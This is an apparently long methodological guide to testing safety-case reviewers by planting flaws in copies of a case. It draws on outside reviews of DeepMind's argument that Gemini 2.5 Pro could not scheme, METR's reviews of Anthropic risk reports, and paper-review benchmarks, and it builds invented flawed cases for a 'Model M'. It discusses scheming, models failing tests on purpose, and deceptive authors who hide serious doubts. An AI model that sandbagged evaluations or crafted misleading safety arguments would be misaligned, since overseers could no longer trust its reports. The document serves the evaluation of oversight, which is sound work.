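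In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) provide a form she could adapt. They drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that the record of a defeater should contain, and built a one-page card around them. The card identifies the claim or evidence affected, describes the problem, and gives the rationale, the underlying assumptions, the severity, the conditions in which the defeater applies, and any remedy. They designed it for developers and auditors and have not yet run user studies, but most of its fields would suit an answer key. They found several published defeaters too general to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work", and an answer key that vague could not be used to score reviewers' answers.

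Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author lists and answers many small doubts but omits the serious ones, so that the case looks thoroughly challenged. A tester can copy this deceptive flaw directly.

### Flaws in safety arguments about AI

Few outsiders have reviewed safety cases for frontier AI, but some of their reviews are very detailed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness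 (enough knowledge of what it is and where it is running). It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also noticed that the top claim in DeepMind's diagram covered any severe harm by a misaligned model, but the text mostly argued about harm through scheming.

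One premise was that humans under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind inferred from this that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically worked. They gave the counterexample of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, without any stealth. That loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but their other example, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, met it. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

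The test results were also weaker evidence than DeepMind needed. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks required the model to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file, so the eleven tasks were far from independent evidence. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed model may have tools, a memory and software for chaining actions. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment.

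These are critics' judgements, and DeepMind might dispute some of them. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter the author's confirmation bias. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the defeaters on the reviewers' list, which suggests another way to plant a flaw: deleting an author's admission of a limitation from a safety case.

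METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) both list their objections. Several of these objections concern a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, the company's main evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

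Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do so within three months, even with better tooling. But three had first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then counted them as negative. METR later learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero.

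METR also found gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic assumed, without argument, that the automation of AI research would give early warning of the automation of every other dangerous kind of research. The new report also left out a claim from an earlier sabotage report, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, although according to METR part of the argument was much weaker without it.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's comments, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. When a developer publishes both versions of such a document, the tester can use them as nearly ready-made flawed and clean copies. The flaw is then a real mistake, in the place where its author made it. The pair is imperfect because a revision usually changes several things at once and some reviewers will have read the originals.

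Outside reviewers' findings also depend on what they are allowed to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A list of flaws compiled from public reviews will probably contain too few flaws that reviewers can find only in the raw evidence.

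### From real flaws to edits

The table below lists edits, based on these findings, that a tester could make to the invented safety case for Model M. In this safety case, the developer infers from the model's failure on 40 test tasks that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack (C1).

| Edit | Where it comes from | Edit to the case for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove needed evidence | The unsupported claim to have treated uncertainties conservatively in the Opalinus Clay case | Delete E4, the tool lists, but keep C4, the claim that the model had the same tools in the tests as it will have in use. |
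| Cite evidence for a different claim | EUROCONTROL's premises about flight crew training | Replace E3, the comparison with past attacks, with a specification of the 40 tasks signed by the same three penetration testers. |
| Ignore interactions between parts | The missing handovers between regions of airspace | Change the log, E2, so that the model had only one tool at a time, and change C4 to "Model M had each of its tools in the tests." |
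| Mismatch test and deployment conditions | The tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without its surrounding software | Limit each test run to one hour, but let the deployed model work on a task for a week. |
| Overstate a statistic | The staff survey, whose lowest answer was "<50%" | Add to C2, the claim that all 40 tasks failed: "It would therefore succeed at fewer than 1% of such tasks." |
| Drop an unfavourable result | The five staff who first gave worrying answers | Number the tasks in the log from 1 to 41 and leave out task 17, which the model solved. |
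| Reason in a circle | Gohar and colleagues' example of a battery that won't fail if it works correctly | Support S1, the assumption that the model was trying to succeed, with the statement that it had no hacking skill to hide. |
| Leave a key term undefined | "Severe harm" in DeepMind's case | Delete the definition of a serious cyberattack from X1. |

The one-tool-at-a-time edit is harder to spot than it looks in the table, because the new C4 is true and differs from the old one by only a few words. But an attacker might need the browser to find a weakness and the command line to exploit it, so failing with each tool separately is weak evidence that the attacker would fail with all of them together.

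Simple arithmetic exposes the overstated statistic. If the 40 tasks were drawn at random, a model able to do 2% of such tasks would still fail all 40 about 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row.

Dropping a result is a fair test only if the safety case still contains evidence of the omission. If the tester removes task 17 and renumbers the rest, no reviewer can find the flaw by reading. A tester may still want to know whether reviewers ask for the original test plan, but that tests their procedure, and she has to give them a way to ask.

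None of the 45 fallacies that Greenwell's readers agreed on was circular reasoning. Perhaps authors seldom argue in a circle, or perhaps circular arguments are hard to spot in long documents. They are worth planting, but they shouldn't make up a large share of the test just because every list of fallacies includes them.

To imitate a deceptive author, the tester can combine edits. She might delete S1 and add a section that raises and answers six minor doubts about the case for Model M, such as whether a brief power cut affected testing. The case would look more thoroughly challenged, but nothing in it would remind a reviewer that the model might have failed on purpose. She could also give the clean copy to a colleague, or to an AI model, with instructions to get a weakened version accepted. That would produce flaws that aren't on her list.

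### Grading severity

A flaw's severity is how far it weakens the top claim. METR's reviews offer a usable scale, on which an issue is minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, significant if it introduces meaningful uncertainty about some claim but does not affect the conclusion, and critical if it is likely to affect that conclusion. Neither of the itemised reviews contains a critical issue. A tester also needs a grade for harmless edits, such as changing 40 tasks to 39 throughout.

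To grade a flaw, she can suppose the author has admitted it, then work upwards from the broken part, asking at each level what the author could still claim. Without E4, nothing in the case supports the claim that the tools were the same, and without that claim the test results may not apply to the deployed model. The missing evidence is therefore a critical flaw in the case as written, even though the developer could repair it in minutes by attaching the lists. The severity of the overstated statistic depends on how the author uses it. It is minor if no higher claim relies on the 1% figure, but critical if the developer's policy permits release only below 1%.

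Where the evidence is numerical, the tester can roughly estimate how much a flaw weakens it by comparing how likely the result is if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose a model able to carry out a serious attack would have a 7% chance of passing each task, and a model unable to do so would pass none. The incapable model is certain to fail all 40 tasks, and the capable one would fail them all 5.5% of the time, so 40 failures are about 18 times as likely from the incapable model. The ratio falls to about 17 with 39 tasks and about 2 with ten. A ratio of 1 would mean the result was no evidence either way.

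Barrett and colleagues asked the same question about the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but reported only verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They thought that numbers would be too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped too much. They are probably right for most flaws in most safety cases, so the tester will have to rely on several experts' judgement. The experts should grade the flaws independently, give reasons, and finish before anyone sees the reviewers' answers, so that nobody downgrades a flaw because all the reviewers missed it.

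The graders also need to compare the flawed copy with the clean one, not with an ideal case. In the clean copy for Model M, S1 is an openly unsupported assumption. Replacing it with a circular argument removes no evidence, so C1 is as well supported as before, although the reader no longer learns that S1 is an assumption. To make the circular argument a severe flaw, the tester would have to strengthen the clean copy first. She could add a result showing that Model M still failed after training on similar tasks, then replace it with the circular argument in the flawed copy.

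METR's review of the R&D section raises a harder problem because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated dangerous research. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would likely have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

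The same flaw can be critical to someone who has only the document and merely significant to someone who knows how the system has performed since it was written. A reviewer might accept a badly flawed case because she has good independent reason to think the system is safe. Her decision could be sensible, but the test would count it as a failure. The tester can avoid this by using an invented or unreleased system, and should also ask reviewers whether the case justifies its top claim rather than whether they believe it.

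### Choosing the mix

Ideally, the mix of planted flaws would match the mix in real safety cases, so that the overall detection rate would apply to real reviews, but nobody knows what that mix is. Greenwell's counts come from three cases, two of them preliminary, and a third of the 45 fallacies repeat the same inference. Gohar and colleagues classified defeaters without estimating how common each type is. The reviews of AI safety arguments cover only two companies.

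The mix of planted flaws can change the overall detection rate more than the quality of the reviewers does. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of contradictions between a claim and its evidence but only 20% of mismatches between test and deployment. The overall detection rate is 76% if eight in ten planted flaws are contradictions and the rest are mismatches, but 34% if those proportions are reversed. A tester should therefore plant enough flaws of each important type to report a separate rate for each. Readers can then recalculate the overall rate if they later learn more about how common each type is.

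The severity of planted flaws should vary independently of how hard they are to spot. If all the critical flaws are obvious, the tester can't tell whether reviewers respond to a flaw's severity or to its obviousness. Barrett's team saw many of the problems in DeepMind's case on a first reading, at least when members pooled their notes. METR learned about the unanswered survey question only by corresponding with Anthropic. A test should include both obvious and hidden flaws, as long as reviewers have some way to find the hidden ones.

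Most of the planted flaws should be critical if the test is meant to measure the acceptance difference. A reviewer can be right to report a minor flaw and still accept the case, so a test full of minor flaws would produce a small acceptance difference even with excellent reviewers. A few copies with only harmless edits are also useful. If reviewers reject those copies more often than the clean ones, they are probably reacting to signs of tampering rather than to the strength of the argument.

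The tester should also keep some types of flaw out of any training the reviewers receive. Greenwell and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to help reviewers, and a board that has studied it will do better on flaws drawn from it. For Anthropic's alignment tests, METR similarly recommends setting some techniques aside and never using them while improving the model. If reviewers do much better on the flaw types they studied than on those the tester held back, they have learned the taxonomy but may not have become better at judging arguments.

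## Writing the flawed and clean versions

After choosing which flaws to plant, the tester needs a safety case to plant them in, called the *base case*. She then writes copies that differ in one known respect, and most of the work is keeping out every other difference. The people with the most practice at this are those who build benchmarks (standard tests) for AI reviewers of scientific papers. Their methods carry over fairly well to safety cases, because papers also make claims that rest on evidence.

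### Choosing and repairing the base case

The reviewers should not have seen the base case before. Someone who remembers the original may notice a changed sentence without following the argument, and an AI model may have read the original in training. To limit this, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in papers from a 2025 machine learning conference that first appeared online after January 2025. The training data of four of the study's five models had ended by then. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers posted on one day in April 2026 and one day in July, after the training data of every model in the study had ended.

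Even a recent paper is unsuitable if reviewers can search the web. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Imitation* that an AI system could find the original of an altered paper online and compare the two. The tester should therefore use an unpublished or invented safety case, or block the reviewers' web access. Google DeepMind's published case would be a poor choice because its critics' objections are also public.

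Next, she asks several experts to attack the base case, giving them plenty of time and access to the evidence. None of them should take part in the later test. Benchmark builders have mostly skipped this step. Xi and colleagues took a conference's acceptance of a paper as sufficient evidence of its quality, as did Dycke and Gurevych (2025) in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. Dycke and Gurevych admit that some accepted papers may be unsound and rely on a large sample to average this out, but a tester with two or three safety cases can't do that.

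An unaltered document can already have many flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues' AI reviewer raised 106 objections to 15 astrophysics papers with no planted flaws. Their adjudication system, made up of AI models and checking software, classified only about 3% of these objections as clearly false and the rest as confirmed or ambiguous.

If the experts find a critical flaw, the tester must repair it or choose another base case. For example, if the log for Model M already showed a success on task 17, every good reviewer would reject both the clean and flawed copies, and the acceptance difference would be zero. Minor flaws already in the base case can stay if the tester records them, so that nobody later scores a report of one as a false alarm.

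### Making one change

The tester should decide which step of the argument to break before she edits any text, then list every passage the change affects. This can take a while because assurance cases can be large. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes two industrial cases with 317 and 506 nodes, one for a car's cruise control and the other for a system that protects the Large Hadron Collider.

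Dycke and Gurevych automated this for papers. A language model first extracts a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy, in which results support conclusions and conclusions support findings. It breaks one link, for example by weakening a result until the conclusion no longer follows, and then edits the text, tables and captions to match. A safety case usually comes with a diagram of its hierarchy, so the tester can start from the diagram, follow the arrows from the part she altered, and search the prose for each name and number she changed.

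For many of their errors, Zubeldia and colleagues instead make a single edit and leave every other mention unchanged, so that one passage gives a sample of 29,000 galaxies and the abstract still gives 290,000. Nobody can dispute that such a paper contains an error, which makes the answer key reliable, but a reviewer can find the error just by comparing two numbers.

### Letting a language model write the flaws

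Xi and colleagues used language models for the whole procedure. They gave each of 623 papers to a model, which listed the paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, the model wrote one error that would undermine it, changing as many passages as the error required, and returned the original text, the new text and an explanation. Because the model worked from the paper's own claims, the researchers did not need a fixed list of error types. They told the model to write mistakes that the paper's authors might really have made. Each mistake was supposed to be one that an expert could identify from the text alone but that a master's student would miss without reading closely.

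They then filtered the errors. A fresh instance of the same model rejected edits whose wording revealed that they were errors and edits that only pointed out a weakness the paper already had. It also rejected errors it thought a model reviewing the paper would find more than about a fifth of the time. A program inserted the rest, discarding any whose supposed original text did not closely match a passage in the paper. Finally, the researchers told another fresh instance that somebody had broken a claim, asked it to find the error, and discarded any it found.

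| Errors remaining after each stage | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Rejecting invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Rejecting errors that seemed too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Matching the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Rejecting errors that the same model found | 1,560 | 632 |
| Producing a readable PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713. When machine learning researchers checked 59 errors from each model, they judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid. The invalid ones mostly restated assumptions or limitations already in the paper.

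One of the published examples shows how hard it is to be sure that an edit has created a real flaw. The original paper simulated dishonest reviewers who bid on each other's submissions to get assigned to them. A bid doubled the score that matched a reviewer to a submission. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid only added 0.1, and left in place the finding that undetected colluders obtained up to 30% of the submissions they wanted. According to Gemini, the method no longer supported the finding. That is plausible, but at the average text similarity in one of the datasets (0.52), a bid added 0.26 to the score before the change and still added 0.1 after it. Someone would have to rerun the simulation to find out whether colluders could still reach 30%.

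Filtering out easy errors also has a drawback, which is that the errors left are a different mix from the one GPT-5 wrote. The filters removed most of its errors, and the first of the two difficulty filters alone removed 96% of those in implementation. Detection rates on the remaining set, such as the best model's 39%, therefore apply only to errors that the researchers selected for being hard. Such a set is useful for ranking strong AI reviewers, which was its purpose. A tester who wants to know how much a review board misses should reject invalid flaws but keep the easy ones, and record how hard each seemed.

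### Grading severity and limiting flaws per copy

Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper, one clean and three flawed. Each flawed copy contains four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency. Each type of error is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Three readings therefore cover twelve errors per paper. The 30 papers contain 357 errors rather than 360 because one had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

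Their levels describe how glaring an error is, not how much damage it does. Changing a ratio in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35 counts as subtle, while dividing a set of models into 40% of one kind and 75% of another counts as blatant. Among the general errors, "subtle" includes a plain typo, and the AI reviewers found the subtle ones more often than the "clear" ones. A tester who borrows the design should replace these levels with severity grades like METR's.

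Teo and colleagues tried to measure directly how important each planted contradiction was in their Contradiction Benchmark. They first had a model contradict randomly chosen sentences, but these ranged from claims in the abstract to minor details. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. They picked one point at each distance from a main claim, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph containing that point to contradict it. The 257 papers yielded 1,164 altered copies, each with one contradiction. The team treats contradictions closer to a main claim as more severe, and supports this by noting that AI reviewers found them more often.

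But authors repeat their main claims, so a contradiction of one is also easier to notice. In the case for Model M, distance from the top claim would be a misleading guide to severity, because leaving out the tool lists (E4) is a critical flaw even though they are two links below that claim.

A tester may want to put several flaws in each copy, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, to learn more from each reviewer, but one flaw could distract the reviewer from another. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in every flawed copy and checked whether AI reviewers' chance of finding one depended on how glaring the other three were. The reviewers found 47% of errors when the most glaring of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The check can't show how reviewers would have done with only one error per copy.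 People may also respond differently from AI reviewers, for instance by searching harder once they have found a flaw that looks deliberate.

If a reviewer rejects a copy with four flaws, the tester can't tell which of them affected the decision. She should plant one flaw per copy to measure the difference in acceptance between flawed and clean versions, and use several only to measure detection.

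### Confirming that the flaw is a flaw

Software can catch clumsy edits. Zubeldia and colleagues' validator rejects an edit unless the passage it is meant to replace appears exactly once in the paper's source files. It also rejects edits that change nothing, alter a citation label or stop the paper from compiling. If an edit fails, the model tries again. A tester can similarly compare the flawed copy with the base case and check that every difference is on her list.

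None of these checks shows that the edit did any harm. For one "subtle" citation error, the model deleted a word from "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" an earlier paper. The shorter description is less informative but still true. The benchmark counts a reviewer who ignores it as having missed an error, even though the reviewer has missed nothing that matters.

The tester therefore needs independent experts. At least two should compare the base case with the flawed copy and judge whether the change weakens the argument, whether the base case already had the same weakness, and how severe the new flaw is. Another should read the flawed copy without knowing what changed, to check whether the flaw can be found from the document alone.

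Experts won't always agree on whether an edit makes a paper unsound. Dycke and Gurevych asked three researchers to check 92 altered papers, and the researchers judged that the edits compromised soundness in about 90% of them. But when more than one researcher checked the same paper, their agreement on this was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much better (0.62) on whether an edit was plausible. Some disputes were over edits as small as adding the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

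The tester should keep the disputed flaws, because a test without them would mostly measure proofreading. But she should report their detection rate separately and base the main result on the flaws the experts agreed on.

### Making the clean copy

An unaltered base case is not always a good clean copy. Planting a flaw can leave traces, such as a change of style or a paragraph that no longer follows from the one before. In an audit of 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions, human raters found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers of very long assurance cases may focus on presentation instead of the argument. Such a reviewer could reject the flawed copy because it reads badly, and the tester would wrongly credit her with noticing the flaw.

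The remedy is to give the clean copy harmless edits of about the same size, in the same parts of the document. Dycke and Gurevych made 391 flawed versions of 133 papers and 540 versions with harmless edits. To make the harmless edits, a model switched sentences between active and passive, changed American spelling to British, added small language errors or rearranged the layout. The harmless versions averaged more edits than the flawed ones (5.8 against 2.6), but the total amount of changed text was comparable.

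These comparisons are essential for AI reviewers, whose reports can change a great deal when only the wording of the document under review changes. In Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, the flaws changed the reviews no more than the harmless edits did. Without the harmless edits for comparison, ordinary variation in the reviews could have looked like a response to the flaws.

Two details of their method would be risky in a test of safety case reviewers. One model wrote the flaws and another made the harmless edits, so the two sets may differ in style. The same writer should do both. Spelling mistakes may also not be harmless edits when the reader is human, since a regulator who sees several may trust the author less.

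An AI reviewer may also recognise text that it wrote. Xi and colleagues left results out of their ranking when the same model had planted the errors and looked for them. Their results were also biased against that model, because the filters had already removed the errors it could find. It is unclear from Zubeldia and colleagues' data whether recognition matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in their machine learning papers but not in their astrophysics papers. Compared with the other two models, it did relatively worse on the machine learning papers with two of the three prompts and relatively better with the third. It is therefore safer to have a person or an unrelated model write the flaws.

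### A worked example

The flaws in this example concern C4, the claim that Model M had the same tools in the tests as it will have in use. Suppose E4, the tool lists, also gives two command-line settings, which control whether the model can install software and whether text appears in colour. Suppose too that E3, the penetration testers' comparison with past attacks, mentions that most of the intruders installed programs to scan networks and guess passwords. The table shows the intact passage and three altered versions.

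| Version | Main text | Tool lists (E4) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "Model M attempted the 40 tasks with a web browser, a command line and a tool for running code. It will have the same tools in use." | Tests: browser, command line (installation on, colour on), code tool. Release: the same. |
| Obvious flaw | "Model M attempted the 40 tasks in a chat window, writing out the commands it would run. Customers will use the same model." | Tests: no tools. Release: as in the intact version. |
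| Subtler flaw | As in the intact version. | Tests: installation off. Everything else as in the intact version. |
| Harmless edit | As in the intact version. | Tests: colour off. Everything else as in the intact version. |

The intact passage is sound as far as the tools are concerned, because the two lists match and support C4.

In the version with the obvious flaw, every statement can be true and the argument still fails. A hacker needs to see what the first command did to choose the second sensibly, so a model's failure in a chat window is weak evidence about what it could do with a working command line. The tester has to make the rest of the safety case match this change. C4 becomes "The tested model is the one that customers will use", A1 (the step from easier tasks to a real attack) loses the words "with the same tools", and the log has to show written answers instead of command-line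 sessions. If she forgets to change A1, a reviewer can catch the mismatch without thinking about how attacks work.

For the subtler flaw, she changes one word in E4 and removes any log lines that show the model installing a program. The main text still sounds right because the tools have the same names. To see the problem, a reviewer must compare the two lists and realise, perhaps with the help of E3, that the deployed model could install the programs that real intruders use.

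The harmless edit also makes the two lists differ by one word, but the colour of the text doesn't affect whether a model can break into a network. This edit is a good comparison for the subtler flaw because a reviewer who only checks that the lists match will object to both. The obvious flaw needs a separate clean copy, in which the tester rewords the main text, C4 and A1 as heavily as in the flawed version but keeps their meaning.

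Rough numbers help to grade the versions. In the intact version, as before, 40 failures are about 18 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one that would pass 7% of the tasks. Suppose the capable model would pass only 2% if it could not install software (the subtler flaw) and 0.5% in a chat window (the obvious flaw). The ratio would then fall to about 2 with the subtler flaw and 1.2 with the obvious one, but stay at 18 with the colour off. If the experts accept figures like these, both flaws are critical, although the subtler one is much harder to spot.

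The answer key for the subtler flaw should contain the exact words before and after each edit, the reason the edit matters, the experts' grades and any native flaws they found. It should also list every place where a reviewer could reasonably point to the problem. Xi and colleagues had a model mark these places for each error, because changing one passage can make another one wrong. Here a reviewer could correctly object to E4, C4 or the sentence about having the same tools.

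### Keeping flawed copies out of real decisions

Xi and colleagues altered papers that were already public, and no editor was waiting for the verdicts. A flawed safety case is more dangerous, because somebody may act on it. If a flawed copy circulates outside the test, the tester can't rely on the ordinary review to catch it, because she is testing whether that review works.

An invented system such as Model M is the safest choice, because nobody can release it. If the tester uses a real case, the reviewers should send their verdicts to her and not to the person who can approve the system. That person should know that a test is under way and have a list of the test files' hashes, which are short codes that change if the file changes, so that he can check any file before acting on it. Every copy can carry the same kind of reference number, since marking the flawed ones as test material would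 alert the reviewers.

A hash won't help if an engineer pastes an altered tool list into the next draft of the real case. After the test, the tester should collect all the copies, tell the reviewers what she changed, and search the current version of the case for the altered passages in her answer key. She has to do the same for the clean copies, since their harmless edits can also be false.

Publishing the copies also risks future AI models training on them, which would spoil the test and could teach the models false statements about a real system. Zubeldia and colleagues published their list of edits without redistributing the papers. This makes the flawed versions less likely to circulate by themselves, although anyone can rebuild them.

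If the experts or reviewers find a serious native flaw in a real case that somebody already relies on, the tester should report it to the system's owner at once, even if this means abandoning the test.

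## Running the review and scoring the answers

The tester has to choose between an announced test, in which the reviewers know that some copies may contain planted flaws, and a covert test, in which they think they are doing an ordinary review. A covert test comes closer to measuring normal work, because people who expect a planted flaw will probably search harder, as Weinberg hoped his programmers would. But it deceives the reviewers, and it is hard to run with an invented safety case, since they may wonder why they have never heard of Model M.

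A compromise is to tell a review board that a few of the cases it receives over the next year will contain planted flaws, without saying which. The members can then consent in advance without knowing when they are being tested. They may still be more alert than usual all year, so their detection rate will probably be higher than that of an untested board.

### Time, evidence and instructions

Reviewers should get as much time as they normally would. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it, so a test that gave them an afternoon would have shown little about how well they normally review safety cases.

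Reviewers also need their usual access to evidence. The subtler flaw in Model M's case is one altered word in the tool lists (E4), so a reviewer who gets only the main text can't find it. If reviewers normally get only the main text, the tester could give the lists to half of them and compare how often each half finds the flaw. She should also log which files each reviewer opens, to distinguish those who never looked at the lists from those who looked and saw nothing wrong. If reviewers can normally question the author, someone has to play the author, with prepared answers that fit the flawed copy.

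The tester should recruit the kind of people who normally read the case, and should present it in a notation they know. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon points out that safety cases have to inform managers, operators and maintenance engineers as well as certifiers, and that writing them in formal logic would exclude many of these readers.

Reviewers usually find more errors when asked to look for them than when asked for an ordinary opinion. The tester can measure both by first collecting a normal review and decision that reviewers can't change later, then telling them that the copy may contain a planted error and giving them more time. A reviewer who finds the flaw only after the hint was able to recognise it but missed it in a normal reading. The extra time also helps, so the improvement isn't due to the hint alone.

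### Who reads which version

No reviewer should see both the flawed and clean copies of the same case, because comparing them would reveal the flaw. The simplest design is to give each reviewer one copy at random. This needs many reviewers, because some reject nearly everything and others almost nothing, and in a small test most of the harsh ones could get the same version by chance.

The alternative is to give each reviewer several different cases. With two cases, M and N, half the reviewers read the flawed M and the clean N, and the rest read the clean M and the flawed N. A harsh reviewer then lowers the acceptance rates of both flawed and clean copies. Half of each group should start with M and half with N, because someone who has just found a suspicious flaw may read the next case differently. If the results suggest this happened often, the tester can analyse only the first case each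 person read.

If a board normally makes the decision, the tester should test a board. Each member should write down their findings and a provisional decision before the meeting, because Porter and colleagues' inspection teams lost about as many faults in meetings as they found there. The individual notes show whether the board missed a flaw entirely or noticed it and then dismissed it in discussion. Testing boards takes many reviewers, though, since five people produce only one decision.

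### What to record

The table lists five outcomes, with examples for a reviewer who read the copy with the altered tool lists.

| Outcome | What the tester records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Whether the reviewer explains what is wrong | "The model couldn't install software in the tests but can after release, so it may do better in use." |
| Location | Whether she points to a passage listed in the answer key | She cites E4. |
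| Severity | How her grade compares with the experts' grade | She calls the flaw minor, and the experts called it critical. |
| Decision | Whether she accepts the case | She accepts it. |
| Confidence | How likely she thinks it is that the case justifies its top claim | 70% |

A reviewer can locate a flaw without saying what it is, for instance by writing "E4 needs work". Xi and colleagues therefore designed their automated scoring to measure whether AI models both locate flaws and say what they are.

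The tester should record reviewers' confidence because it can change when their decision doesn't. If everyone accepts both versions, but average confidence is 85% for the clean copy and 65% for the flawed one, the flaw had some effect. The tester should also ask reviewers what share of the serious problems they think they found, since the professionals in Basili and Selby's study greatly overestimated their share.

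Reviewers often accept a case with conditions, so the tester needs a rule for scoring these answers before she sees any. "Accept once the developer has repeated the tests with installation on" counts as a rejection of the case as it stands, while "Accept, but correct the spelling in the next edition" counts as an acceptance.

The next table gives invented results for 40 reviews of a copy with a critical flaw. It shows why she has to record both whether the reviewer found the flaw and what the reviewer decided.

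| | Accepted the case | Rejected the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Did not find the flaw | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

Of the 40 reviewers, 20 found the flaw, a detection rate of 50%. Eight of those 20 accepted the case anyway, so only 12 reviewers (30%) found the flaw and rejected the case. The eight may have thought the flaw was minor or assumed that the developer would fix it, and their severity grades would help show which.

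Six reviewers rejected the flawed copy without finding the flaw. Suppose another 40 reviewers read the clean copy and ten of them (25%) rejected it. Among those who missed the flaw in the flawed copy, the rejection rate was 30%, so most of those six would probably have rejected the clean copy too. Acceptance was 75% for the clean copy and 55% for the flawed one, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the tester had recorded only decisions, she wouldn't know that eight reviewers had found a critical flaw and accepted the case anyway, and if she had recorded only detection, she would have counted them as successes.

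Some of the 12 may also have had another reason for rejecting the case, so the tester should ask everyone who rejects it which problems the developer would have to fix before they would accept it.

### Matching comments to the answer key

Before scoring, the tester has to decide which of a reviewer's writings count. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer of that name on papers with planted errors, counted an error as detected only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Sometimes the AI had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. Human reviewers also note flaws in the margin that they leave out of their reports. The final report should determine the score, because that is what decision-makers read, but the notes show whether a reviewer missed the flaw or noticed it and didn't report it.

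At least two adjudicators should independently compare the comments with the answer key, without knowing who wrote each comment, what that reviewer decided or which version the reviewer read. Comments that quote an altered passage will reveal the version, but vague comments, which are the easiest to read too much into, usually won't.

The tester should mix comments from reviews of the clean copy into the set the adjudicators score. Some reviewers would write "test conditions may differ from deployment" about any AI safety case. If the adjudicators match such comments to the planted flaw in 10% of the clean-copy reviews, the matching rule is too loose, and some of the apparent detections on the flawed copy are probably also due to luck.

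Comments that match nothing in the key may describe native flaws that the experts missed. Reviewers should get credit for these in a separate count, because the detection rate covers only planted flaws. The tester should add each confirmed native flaw to her list and check who else reported it. If the flaw is critical, the reviewers who rejected the clean copy were right, and she can no longer use the acceptance difference for that case as planned.

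The remaining comments are false alarms or matters of opinion. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies as the share of a reviewer's objections that were clearly false. This share can rise even when the reviewer raises fewer false alarms. On the machine learning papers, more detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to nine, but the share rose from 9% to 13% because its total objections fell from 131 to 69. The tester should therefore also report the number of false alarms per review.

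### Language models as judges

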